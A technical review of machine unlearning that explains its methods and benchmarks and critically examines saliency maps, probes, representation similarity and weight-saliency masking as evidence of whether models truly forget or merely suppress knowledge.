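# Interpreting machine unlearning: explaining why forgetting succeeds or fails with saliency, internal representations, training dynamics and loss landscapes

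## What unlearning does and what there is to explain

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been part of its training, or so that it loses certain knowledge. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and data-protection law motivated most early work. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a "right to be forgotten", but deleting a person's records from a database does not change a model already trained on them. The uses of unlearning have since widened, and *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) lists among them removing copyrighted books, artistic styles, backdoors, poisoned training data and knowledge that could help someone develop weapons.

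Researchers have mostly judged unlearning by testing the model's outputs. Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of trained models, gives reason to distrust these tests, because a model can pass them and still encode what its developers wanted to remove.

### The reference point: retraining

Unlearning starts from an original model trained on a data set $D$. A removal request splits $D$ into a forget set $D_f$, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set $D_r$ of the remaining data, on which the model should perform as well as before. The usual standard of comparison is the retrained model, which the developer trains from scratch on $D_r$ alone, so the forget set has no influence on it.

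Neel and colleagues gave this comparison a precise form in 2021, with a definition modelled on differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a result). Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the training algorithm and $\mathcal{U}$ the unlearning algorithm. For every set $R$ of possible weight settings, the definition requires

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D_r)\in R]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D),D_f,D)\in R]+\delta,$$

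and the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, somebody who holds the weights can hardly tell which of the two procedures produced them. The comparison is between distributions because every training run depends on a random seed, so two honest retrainings already give slightly different weights.

Exact unlearning meets this standard without error, most simply by retraining the model. A variant called SISA reduces the computation by dividing the data into parts and storing checkpoints during training, so that the developer only has to retrain from a checkpoint that the forget set had not yet affected. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this takes a lot of storage and does not help with a model that has already been trained. All other methods are forms of approximate unlearning,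 which uses little computation to change the original model so that it resembles the retrained one, usually without a guarantee. Some approximate methods come with proofs, but these require the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which nobody can compute for a large language model.

### What the methods optimise

Most approximate methods fine-tune the original model on a loss designed for unlearning. Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to output $y$ given input $x$.

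Random labelling replaces the label of each forget example with a randomly drawn one, $\tilde y$, and then trains in the ordinary way:

$$L_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\log \pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)].$$

For language models the substitute is often a made-up answer or "I don't know".

Gradient ascent keeps the true label and reverses the direction of training. The developer minimises

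$$L_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)],$$

which makes the original answer less and less probable. The hope is to undo the descent that taught the model the forget set in the first place. This loss has no lower bound, and a model that trains on it for too long collapses into gibberish.

Gradient difference adds a term that holds the retain set in place, $L_{\mathrm{GA}}+L_{\mathrm{RT}}$, where $L_{\mathrm{RT}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{D_r}[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$ is the ordinary training loss on $D_r$.

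Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed as a remedy for the collapse, treats every forget example as an answer that a human rater has rejected:

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\!\left[\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

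Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss cannot fall below zero, and as $\beta$ approaches zero its gradient becomes that of gradient ascent.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on a hidden layer instead of the output. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) gives its standard form. With $M_\theta(x)$ for the activations of the model under change and $M_0(x)$ for those of the frozen original, the developer minimises

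$$\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\lVert M_\theta(x)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\lVert M_\theta(x)-M_0(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is a random unit vector, $c$ sets how far the activations have to move and $\alpha$ weighs the two terms. Text from the forget set thus ends up at an arbitrary place in activation space, while other text stays near where it was. Qiu and colleagues note that the method in practice updates only three neighbouring layers.

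None of these formulas includes the retrained model. Each loss falls when the outputs or activations change in a certain way, whichever weights produce the change. RMU is an especially clear example, because nothing about training without the forget set would move a model's activations to $c\,\mathbf{u}$.

### Benchmarks and output tests

According to *K-Bench* (2026), three benchmarks dominate the evaluation of unlearning in language models. TOFU, by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), consists of 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 and then try to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. MUSE, by Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), tests the removal of news articles or the Harry Potter books and scores the result on six criteria, from verbatim copying to the effect of repeated removal requests. WMDP, by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), uses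 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The version in *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a toolkit that combines the three benchmarks, has 3,668 questions.

One test of unlearning is forget accuracy, the share of forget examples that the model still answers correctly. The right target can be above zero, because a model retrained without these examples may still answer many of them correctly by generalising from similar ones. To account for this, TOFU computes a truth ratio for each question, which is the average probability of several false answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased true one. It then uses a statistical test to compare the distribution of these ratios on the forget set with the distribution from a model that never trained on the removed authors.

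Retained utility is performance on everything except the target. TOFU measures it on the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and general world facts, which can reveal damage at increasing distances from the target.

Membership inference attacks use a model's outputs to infer whether a given example was in its training set. They work because models tend to have a lower loss on examples they were trained on. Lee and colleagues explain that an unlearned model can still reveal which examples were in the forget set if its loss on them stays as low as it would for training data, or if it becomes abnormally high. Most of the eight methods they compared reduced memorisation to some degree, but only one did so without severe leakage of this kind.

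So the output tests are not trivial to pass, but a model can pass them while retaining what it was meant to forget. Suppose an image classifier has ten classes, one of them "cat". Its last hidden layer turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the output layer computes a score for every class from that list. One of the numbers is about 5 for cats and about 0 for everything else, and the cat score is this number plus a constant. If the constant is set to −100, the classifier never outputs "cat" again. Forget accuracy on cats is zero, and accuracy on the other nine classes is no worse than before. A membership test that relies on the predicted class has little information for telling training cats from unfamiliar ones, since both are now scattered over the remaining classes. Yet the hidden layer has not changed. Cats still form a tight group there, well apart from dogs and lorries,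 and resetting the constant restores the whole class.

This is suppression, in which the model stops expressing the target knowledge but still encodes it in a recoverable form. In deletion, the knowledge is no more recoverable from the unlearned model than from the retrained model. The results of the output tests above are consistent with both. The same problem arises with language models, since a model may decline every question about a person, and Maini and colleagues ask how anyone could then know whether the information is gone.

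It matters that deletion is defined by comparison with retraining, because a classifier trained on no cats would probably still group cat photographs to some extent. Features that separate dogs from lorries, such as fur and ears, also apply to cats. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Suppression or Deletion*, defining deletion as the complete removal of class-specific representations from every layer. By that standard, even a model retrained on the retain set fails if the retraining starts from a pretrained checkpoint, as it did in their experiments, because pretraining had already supplied the features. A finding of "mere suppression" can therefore mean different things under the two standards.

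### Removing examples and removing concepts

The right reference model also depends on the request. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the word "unlearning" has come to cover two separate problems. They propose calling the first "untraining", which means reversing the effect of training on the particular examples in the forget set. The inequality given earlier defines untraining. They reserve "unlearning" for the second problem, which is removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent, including instances outside the forget set.

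Suppose a user asks for twenty photographs of her cat to be removed from a training set with thousands of cats. A model retrained without them still learns about cats from the other photographs and will most likely recognise hers as a cat. Successful untraining preserves this ability and may require almost no change to the model, except where it has memorised something. If one of the twenty photographs was mislabelled "chair", only a model trained on it would call that cat a chair, and the model should stop doing so after untraining.

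If the developer instead wants a model without the concept "cat" and has these twenty photographs as samples, retraining on the retain set gives the wrong target. The appropriate reference is $\mathcal{A}(D\setminus D_{\text{full}})$, a model trained on no cats, where $D_{\text{full}}$ is the set of all examples of the concept in the training data. The two problems have the same solution when the forget set contains every example of the concept.

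Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the existing terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning" are ambiguous between what a method takes in and what it achieves. Feeding specific examples to an algorithm may change nothing, remove those examples, or wipe out a concept. The distinction matters in practice. In experiments they cite on corrupted training data, methods that worked when the forget set held all the corrupted examples failed badly when it held only some. Membership inference also becomes misleading, because an attacker may find no trace of the twenty photographs in a model that recognises every other cat.

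Their definition for concepts is only a sketch, and they concede that in practice nobody may be able to list $D_{\text{full}}$. For a broad capability such as detecting edges in images, there is no natural subset of the data whose removal would define the target. WMDP is close to this case. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out that Zephyr-7B, the language model it uses for this benchmark, was never fine-tuned on the forget corpus, so the hazardous knowledge comes from its general training. Outside researchers cannot repeat that training with the relevant documents left out. They can produce the reference model for TOFU with about an afternoon of fine-tuning and check a claim of deletion against it. Without such a model for WMDP, the evidence for deletion has to come from failed attempts to recover the knowledge.

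### Looking past the outputs

Three methods for making such attempts and comparisons recur throughout the research. The first is the linear probe, a linear classifier that researchers train on a model's frozen hidden activations to test what they encode. In the example above, a probe on the last hidden layer would easily identify the cats. Li and colleagues trained a probe at each layer of a language model after unlearning to choose among the four options of a WMDP question, using half of the biology and cybersecurity questions for training and the other half for testing. High accuracy shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, although the model itself may not use it. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that the information is absent, since it could be stored in a form that no linear classifier can read.

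Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two sets of activations are, for instance those of an unlearned and a retrained model on the same images. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two tables of activations, one row per input, with the mean of each column subtracted. The products $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$ record how strongly each pair of inputs resemble one another inside each model. In its linear form,

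$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}},$$

which runs from 0, for unrelated arrangements, to 1, for arrangements that are identical up to rotation and overall scale. Individual neurons in the two models need not correspond. The price is that a whole layer shrinks to one number, which does not reveal whether a difference concerns the cats or something else. Differences in these tables of resemblances have consequences all the same. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, prove that if two models agree on their outputs but differ in this respect, a single training step on their output layers can break the agreement.

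Relearning is the return of forgotten behaviour when someone trains the unlearned model further. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) describes a test on TOFU in which a model unlearns ten authors and an attacker then trains it for three epochs (passes through the data) on a fifth of the forget set, about 40 of its 200 question-answer pairs. If the answers to the other 160 also return, the new training data can hardly have supplied all of them. Here too the retrained model is the proper control, because any competent model learns something from 40 examples.

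Besides recoverability, an explanation of why unlearning succeeded or failed has to cover where the update acts, what remains afterwards, and why the optimisation ended where it did. The update to the cat classifier changed a single constant in the output layer, whereas another method might alter the layers that build the cat features. Scores for individual inputs and weights can help to tell such cases apart. Researchers can examine what remains with probes, similarity measures and relearning tests, and with experiments that transplant internal states from one model run into another. Many settings of the weights would give the same loss, and which one the optimisation reaches depends on the gradients along the way and on the shape of the loss around the original model, where a solution that hides the knowledge may lie closer than one that removes it.

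## Which parts of the input an unlearned model responds to

An input saliency map scores each pixel of an image, or each token of a text, by how much it affects a model's output. Researchers compare maps from before and after unlearning and take the difference as a sign of what the model has stopped using. Weight saliency instead scores the model's parameters, and some unlearning methods use it to choose which weights to update.

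### Computing a map

The simplest map for an image classifier is a gradient. Let $S_c(x)$ be the model's score for class $c$ on image $x$, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The map is

$$E(x)=\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x},$$

which measures how fast the score changes when each pixel changes slightly. Gradient maps of deep networks tend to look noisy, so many studies use Grad-CAM, which works on a coarser grid. The last convolutional layers of an image network produce a stack of feature maps $A^1, A^2,\dots$, small grids that record where in the image certain patterns occur. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid and uses the averages as weights:

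$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad M_c=\max\Big(0,\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big),$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. Enlarged to the size of the image, $M_c$ is a heatmap of the regions that raise the score for $c$.

Both maps depend on the choice of $c$. In the cat classifier example, unlearning changed only a constant added to the cat score. The gradient does not depend on that constant, so the "cat" map is exactly the same before and after unlearning. A researcher who maps whichever class the model predicts would instead compare a cat map with, say, a dog map and find a large change, even though the hidden layers did not change.

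For text, a common approach is to delete a token and observe what happens to the answer. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write $LP(x,y)$ for the average log-probability per token of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and define the contribution of token $x_i$ as

$$C(x_i,y)=LP(x,y)-LP(x\setminus\{x_i\},y).$$

A positive value means the token makes the answer more likely. The calculation needs the model's output probabilities but none of its internal states.

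Suppose a model has learned that the river Teln runs through the town of Tarnholt, and a developer tries to remove this fact. The model answers the question "Which river crosses Tarnholt?" with "Teln" before unlearning and "Danube" afterwards. The town, its river and the scores below are invented.

| Word removed | Before unlearning, for "Teln" | After unlearning, for "Danube" | After unlearning, for "Teln" |
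|---|---|---|---|
| Which | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| river | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| crosses | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tarnholt | 5.0 | −0.1 | 3.8 |

Before unlearning, the log-probability of "Teln" is −0.1 with the full question and −5.1 without the town's name, so the name scores 5.0. After unlearning, the name still makes "Teln" about 45 times more probable ($e^{3.8}$, last column), but "Danube", a guess at a famous river, is now more probable. The name contributes nothing to "Danube", so scoring only the new answer would wrongly suggest that the model no longer connects Tarnholt with any river.

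### Image heatmaps before and after unlearning

Papers on unlearning in image models often include heatmaps as a final illustration that a method works. *Boundary Unlearning* (2023) removes a class by shifting the decision boundary so that its images fall into neighbouring classes. In one experiment, a ResNet-50 had to forget one of ten celebrities from the VGGFace2 photo collection. On pictures of that person, the original model's heatmap covered the face and the retrained model's did not, while one of the two proposed variants produced a heatmap that covered only the background. The paper concludes that the model's output contains hardly any information about the forgotten data. This is fair for the output but does not extend to the rest of the network. The unlearned model still told the other nine celebrities apart with about 98% accuracy on their training photographs, presumably by their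 faces.

Pujol Vidal, Johansen and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Machine Unlearning with Explainable AI*, used measurements instead of visual impressions. Their data set has about a million thermal images of a harbour front, and their model counts the people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles in each. To simulate a privacy request, they subtracted the people from the labels and made the model forget how to count them. They compared a model retrained on the new labels with four quicker alternatives: plain fine-tuning, and fine-tuning after pruning weights, reinitialising weights or adding noise to them. They made the heatmaps with SIDU, a gradient-free method that turns the feature maps of the last convolutional layer into masks and weighs each mask by its effect on the output.

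Pujol Vidal and colleagues mainly measure the share of a heatmap's total intensity that falls inside the boxes around people. It was 0.40% for the original model, 0.28% after fine-tuning, 0.20% after adding noise and 0.12% after retraining. The noise method halved the share, while retraining cut it by 69%, and they conclude that some attention to human patterns remains. Judging whether halving is enough requires the retrained model for comparison, because a model that never learned to count people may still respond to them when they ride bicycles.

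These numbers are weak evidence, however. Even in the model trained to count people, more than 99% of the heat lay outside the boxes around people, partly because people look tiny from a high camera. The share on the remaining objects rose to between 0.55% and 0.76% in the unlearned models, against 0.33% in the retrained one. The paper counts this rise as an improvement, but it is a deviation if retraining is the standard. The pixel-by-pixel differences from the original model's heatmap were most spread out for the retrained model. But that model started from random weights, while the others started from the original model's weights, so its heatmap would probably have differed more even if the labels had not changed.

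Maps can also change for images outside the set to be forgotten. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and removed 5,000 randomly chosen training images. They drew Grad-CAM maps for a handful of pictures, including a car from the test set. The original model recognised the car with 99.8% confidence, but its map was almost blank. The unlearned model recognised it with 67% confidence and the retrained model with 99%, and both maps followed the car's outline. The researchers attribute the blank map to their choice to draw the maps from an early layer, because the original model's decision depended on deeper ones. A blank map for a forgotten image could have the same cause.

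Saliency maps are better suited to explaining collateral damage, because this damage is a change in the model's output and saliency maps describe the output. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) examines amnesiac unlearning, which subtracts the weight updates that the developer stored while training on batches containing the forget set. In LeNet, a small convolutional network, regions that had been important for retained classes became insignificant after full subtraction, and accuracy on these classes fell. A partial version of the method preserved both the importance of these regions and the accuracy.

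### Prompt attribution in language models

Zhang and colleagues applied token removal to three language models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. The material to forget was BBC news articles, the Harry Potter books and the biosecurity part of WMDP. They tested six methods. Four combined gradient ascent or NPO with either the ordinary training loss on the retain set or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on that set. The other two were RMU and task vectors. The task-vector method overtrains a copy of the model on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, because "100GB" scored zero on the usual word-overlap metric when the reference answer was "100 gigabytes".

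For each question, they identified the key tokens, which are the prompt tokens with the largest positive contributions to the model's answer. They represented the key tokens before and after unlearning as lists of ones and zeros, then compared the lists by cosine similarity. If the set shrinks from "Harry" and "Potter" to "Harry" alone, the similarity is 0.71. They counted any value above 0.5 as keeping the correct focus. "Focus" here means influence on the answer and is unrelated to the attention weights inside the model. The table gives the share of questions on which the models kept their focus, averaged over the six methods.

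| Forget set | Answer still correct | Answer now wrong |
|---|---|---|
| News | 69.6% | 35.4% |
| Books | 49.6% | 28.2% |
| WMDP | 24.3% | 18.0% |

Zhang and colleagues infer from this that unlearning appears to work by disrupting the model's focus on the keywords that support the correct answer. The share was lower for wrong answers with every method on every benchmark, but the gap ranged from less than one percentage point to 57. They suggest that the gap is small on WMDP because multiple-choice questions constrain the response and make the model less dependent on keywords.

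Several features of the design weaken the causal claim. Each score explains the answer the model gave, so when unlearning changes the answer, the study compares explanations of two different answers. Some loss of overlap is therefore likely for any wrong answer, whatever caused the error. In the Tarnholt example, the key token changes from "Tarnholt" to "river", a similarity of 0, but it remains "Tarnholt" if one scores the old answer in the unlearned model. The researchers also tuned the key-token thresholds using the difference between correct and incorrect answers, which is close to the difference they then report. On WMDP, the models had lost the correct focus on about three quarters of the questions they still answered correctly, so those answers evidently did not depend on it.

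A separate experiment gives better evidence of suppression. Zhang and colleagues changed only the wording of the prompts, keeping the weights fixed and having the model always choose its most probable next token. On average, 51% of the apparently forgotten answers returned for News, 31% for Books and 54% for WMDP. The baseline, an existing technique that repeatedly samples answers at random, recovered 34%, 15% and 31%. Since the added wording did not supply the answers, the models must still have encoded many of them. The WMDP figure probably overstates how much the models retained, because the questions have only four options and the researchers tried several wordings for each. The study did not test the same prompts on a retrained model, which would show how many answers return by luck.

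Zhang and colleagues use the same scores to explain collateral damage. When unlearning goes too far, the contributions of all prompt tokens vanish and the model produces the same kind of nonsense whatever the question. They attribute this to a loss that penalises every token of the forget text equally. In "When did Samuel Paty get killed?", only the name and "killed" relate to the target knowledge, but training also disrupts the model's use of "when", "did" and "get", which it needs elsewhere.

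This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is an example and an argument from how the losses work. A model that ignores its prompt will have contributions near zero whatever the cause, which could also be the unbounded loss of gradient ascent. Testing the explanation would require penalising only the relevant tokens and checking whether the damage shrinks at the same level of forgetting. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) makes the same diagnosis and proposes a method that updates the model only on the output tokens whose predictions are most sensitive to the target knowledge.

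Zhang and colleagues also tracked each method at five checkpoints during training, recording how many answers they could recover and how often the model produced irrelevant or meaningless text. No method scored low on both measures. With NPO plus the prediction penalty, many answers were recoverable early in training, and the model often produced irrelevant or meaningless text later. RMU produced less of this text but left much of the knowledge recoverable.

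### From a changed map to missing knowledge

A saliency map can be evidence about unlearning only if it depends on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same maps even when every weight was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model. Such maps would look intact after any unlearning procedure, however destructive.

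Maps that multiply the gradient by the input are harder to judge, because the image itself supplies the outline. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird remained visible, although the signs of the scores soon bore no relation to the original ones. The same problem affects the maps in *Zero-shot Class Unlearning via Layer-wise Relevance Analysis and Neuronal Path Perturbation* (2024), which distribute the output score backwards through the layers. One common version of this technique is equivalent, for some networks, to multiplying the gradient by the input. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the paper's maps changed for the forgotten class and hardly at all for another class. But Adebayo and colleagues found that the input's shape influenced maps especially strongly on MNIST, where the background is zero, so the stable maps are weak evidence that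 the other classes escaped damage.

The randomisation test has drawn criticism. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that its result depends on the data. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random model. However, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirms that methods which leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomised weights. Passing the test is still only a minimum requirement, because it shows that a map depends on the weights but does not show which change in the weights altered the map.

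The missing comparison is with a retrained model, preferably several trained with different random seeds. If the unlearned model's maps differ from those of a retrained model by no more than the maps of two retrained models differ from each other, the unlearned model uses the input as it should for that output. The studies above that include a retrained model use only one, so they cannot separate the effect of the forget set from that of the seed.

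Even a perfect match between heatmaps would not show whether the hidden layers had changed. In many image networks, the output layer is a single linear step applied to the averaged feature maps, so Grad-CAM's weights $\alpha_k$ are the output layer's weights for class $c$, up to a constant factor. A developer who alters only those weights can completely change the heatmap without changing any feature map. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, found that several unlearning methods reach comparable accuracy on the forget and retain sets when they train only the output layer. To find out what information the earlier layers still hold, researchers have to probe them directly or use activation patching, which copies internal states from one run to another.

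## Choosing which weights to update

Many unlearning methods change only some of a model's weights. A weight saliency mask selects the weights that most strongly affect the loss on the forget set for updating and freezes the rest. If a network stores what it learned from the forget set in a limited number of weights, updating only those weights could remove the knowledge without harming the rest of the model. Fan, Liu and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *SalUn* (2023), short for "saliency unlearning".

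### How SalUn works

SalUn first measures how sensitive the forget loss is to each weight. The forget loss $L_f$ is the ordinary training loss on the forget set with the true labels, which is the gradient-ascent loss $L_{\mathrm{GA}}$ with its sign reversed. The saliency of a weight is the absolute value of this loss's gradient at that weight, computed once in the original model $\theta_o$. A threshold $\gamma$ turns the scores into a binary mask:

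$$m_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \left|\partial L_f/\partial\theta_i\right|_{\theta=\theta_o}\ge\gamma,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Fan and colleagues usually set $\gamma$ to the median absolute gradient, which selects half the weights. If four weights have gradients of 0.02, −0.90, 0.10 and 0.40, $\gamma$ is 0.25 and the mask is (0, 1, 0, 1). The CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18 in *Deep Unlearning* (2023) has 11,173,962 parameters, so about 5.6 million would remain trainable.

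SalUn then fine-tunes the model with random labels on the forget set and true labels on the retain set. In the notation used earlier, the loss is $L=L_{\mathrm{RL}}+\alpha L_{\mathrm{RT}}$, and each step changes only the selected weights:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,(m\odot\nabla L(\theta)),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. For image generators, SalUn trains the model to respond to the prompt for the unwanted concept as it would to a different prompt.

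Fan and colleagues claimed that weight saliency makes unlearning more accurate, more stable and closer to retraining. They measured closeness by the average gap, the mean absolute difference from the retrained model on four scores: error on the forget set, accuracy on the retain set, accuracy on test images and success in membership inference. For a ResNet-18 that had to forget a random 10% of CIFAR-10, adding the saliency mask to random labelling reduced the average gap from 7.15 to 1.15 percentage points.

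About 96% of that improvement came from the membership score, which was 37.4 without the mask and 14.4 with it, against 12.9 for the retrained model. The gap in forget-set error stayed at 2.4 points. When Fan and colleagues added the mask to plain fine-tuning on the retain set, the average gap fell from 3.78 to 2.37, but test accuracy also fell, from 94.1% to 89.9%. A mask therefore does not always protect the model's other abilities. It also adds a setting to tune, the share of frozen weights. Fan and colleagues searched over this share as well as the learning rate, and the extra search alone can make a method look better.

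The mask saved no time either. Random labelling took 2.64 minutes without it and 2.66 with it, because the computer still has to calculate the gradient for every weight.

### Saliency masks against random masks

These comparisons do not show whether SalUn chose the right weights or whether limiting updates to any equally large set of weights would have helped. They also cover only the networks' outputs. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred narrower classes, and made them forget one class at a time, using ten classes from each data set and three random seeds.

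Every run for a given class started from the same original model, trained for ten epochs with the same loss and learning rate, and differed only in the mask. One mask selected half the weights by saliency, another selected half at random, and a third condition trained all the weights. Habbati and colleagues also tried a Fisher mask, which ranks weights by the average of the squared gradient over batches. Unlike SalUn's score, this average stays high when a weight's gradient is positive in some batches and negative in others.

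Judged by the model's outputs, saliency masking, random masking and unmasked training all succeeded completely, with a forget accuracy of 0.0%. In Fan and colleagues' own test of class forgetting, the model still classified about 11% of the forget images correctly after unmasked random labelling, compared with 0.1% when the mask was used. The training settings may therefore explain why unmasked training did worse in that test.

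Habbati and colleagues then used prototype recovery to test what the hidden layers still encoded. An attacker averages the last hidden layer's activations for five images of the forgotten class to get a prototype, then checks whether new images of that class lie closer to it than to the other classes' prototypes. This requires no further training of the network. The table gives the share of new images that the attack identified.

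| Weights that could change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Half, by saliency | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Half, at random | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| Half, by Fisher score | 93.4% | 25.6% |
| All | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| None (retrained model) | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| None (untrained network) | 25.5% | 22.4% |

Habbati and colleagues used equivalence tests to check whether the data rule out a true difference between masks of 5 percentage points or more in either direction. An ordinary significance test cannot establish that masks are equally good, since a small or noisy experiment can also fail to find a difference. They averaged results over the three seeds, so each class counted as one observation. On CIFAR-10, the tests ruled out a difference of that size for every pair of masks ($p<0.001$).

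This is good evidence that SalUn's choice of weights does not remove a class from the hidden layers, but weaker evidence about which weights would matter for a method that did. The attack had already identified 94.3% of the images in the original models, so none of the masks had caused much forgetting that a better choice of weights could have improved.

The prototype results on CIFAR-100 are inconclusive. Even the retrained models scored only three points above untrained networks, and recovery varied greatly between seeds. For maple trees without a mask, it was 27%, 57% and 13%. The tests established neither a difference nor equivalence between the saliency mask, the random mask and no mask. Habbati and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 40 classes instead of ten.

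Linear probes gave steadier results. After unlearning with the saliency mask, a probe recognised 98.0% of the forgotten class's images on CIFAR-10 and 92.5% on CIFAR-100. Results for the other masks were within 0.2 points of each other on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 points on CIFAR-100, and passed the equivalence test on both data sets. However, probes also recognised 91.8% and 87.4% of these images in the retrained models. Most of the probe's accuracy therefore comes from features that a network learns from the other classes, and only the remaining five or six points suggest suppression.

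Longer training could explain part of this excess. The original models trained for 182 epochs and the retrained ones for 40, so the unlearned models may have inherited better general features from the originals. The 52-point gap in prototype recovery on CIFAR-10 is harder to explain this way.

There is also reason to doubt that the labels in this experiment were random. On CIFAR-10, Habbati and colleagues found that the forgotten images of each class ended up in the same wrong class with the saliency mask, the random mask and no mask, which they attribute to the geometry of the feature space. But that wrong class was always the next one in the data set's standard order. Aeroplanes were classified as cars, cars as birds, and so on to trucks, which were classified as aeroplanes. On CIFAR-100, the unmasked models mostly classified apples as aquarium fish, pears as pickup trucks and tanks as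 telephones, which are again the next classes in alphabetical order.

Visual similarity is unlikely to explain this pattern. The code probably gave every forget image the label after its true one in the list, instead of a random label. The comparison between masks would still be fair, since all conditions would have used the same labels. But if every cat image is labelled "deer", the network can keep cats grouped together and change only the label it gives the group. Random labels vary from one cat image to the next, so there is no single new label to learn. The high recovery rates may therefore not apply to random labelling as Fan and colleagues defined it.

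### Gradient concentration and mask overlap

Habbati and colleagues attribute the equal results to the concentration of the gradient in the network's late layers. A ResNet-18 consists of an initial convolution, four blocks of layers and an output layer. Before any unlearning, they squared the forget-loss gradient at every weight and summed the squares within each part of the network. The last two blocks and the output layer accounted for about 92% of the total on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100. They argue that if the update falls mostly in these layers whatever the mask, the exact choice of weights can make little difference. Their CKA measurements fit this account. Whether they used the saliency mask, the random mask or no mask, activations in the first three blocks stayed close to those of the original model, while those in the fourth changed considerably.

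The 92% figure mostly reflects the size of the late layers. The paper's counts of selected weights imply that the last two blocks and the output layer hold about 94% of all weights, so their share of the squared gradient is about what an even spread would give, and on CIFAR-100 it is lower. On CIFAR-10, the squared gradient is somewhat concentrated at the very end of the network, where the fourth block and the output layer have about 75% of the weights and 83% of the squared gradient.

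The saliency mask also doesn't favour the late layers as a whole. On CIFAR-10 it selected 67% of the weights in the first block but only 48% of those in the fourth, while a random mask selects 50% of each. Both masks leave about four million weights trainable in the fourth block, which may be enough to explain why they produce similar changes there, even without concentrated gradients.

Habbati and colleagues also examined whether SalUn selects different weights for different classes. They measured the overlap of two masks $A$ and $B$ by the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one:

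$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Two random masks that each select half the weights will have a quarter of all weights in common and cover three quarters between them, so chance gives $J_0=1/3$. On CIFAR-10, the masks for two different classes had an average overlap of 0.397. The paper's specificity index rescales this so that 0 means chance and 1 means identical masks:

$$\frac{J-J_0}{1-J_0}=\frac{0.397-0.333}{1-0.333}\approx0.096.$$

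On CIFAR-100 the index was 0.107. Habbati and colleagues conclude that the masks overlap heavily and that SalUn would select largely the same weights for any class. The numbers do not support this conclusion, because an index of 0.397 means that two masks share about 57% of their selected weights, and chance alone would give 50%. If SalUn selected the same weights for every class, the index would be close to 1.

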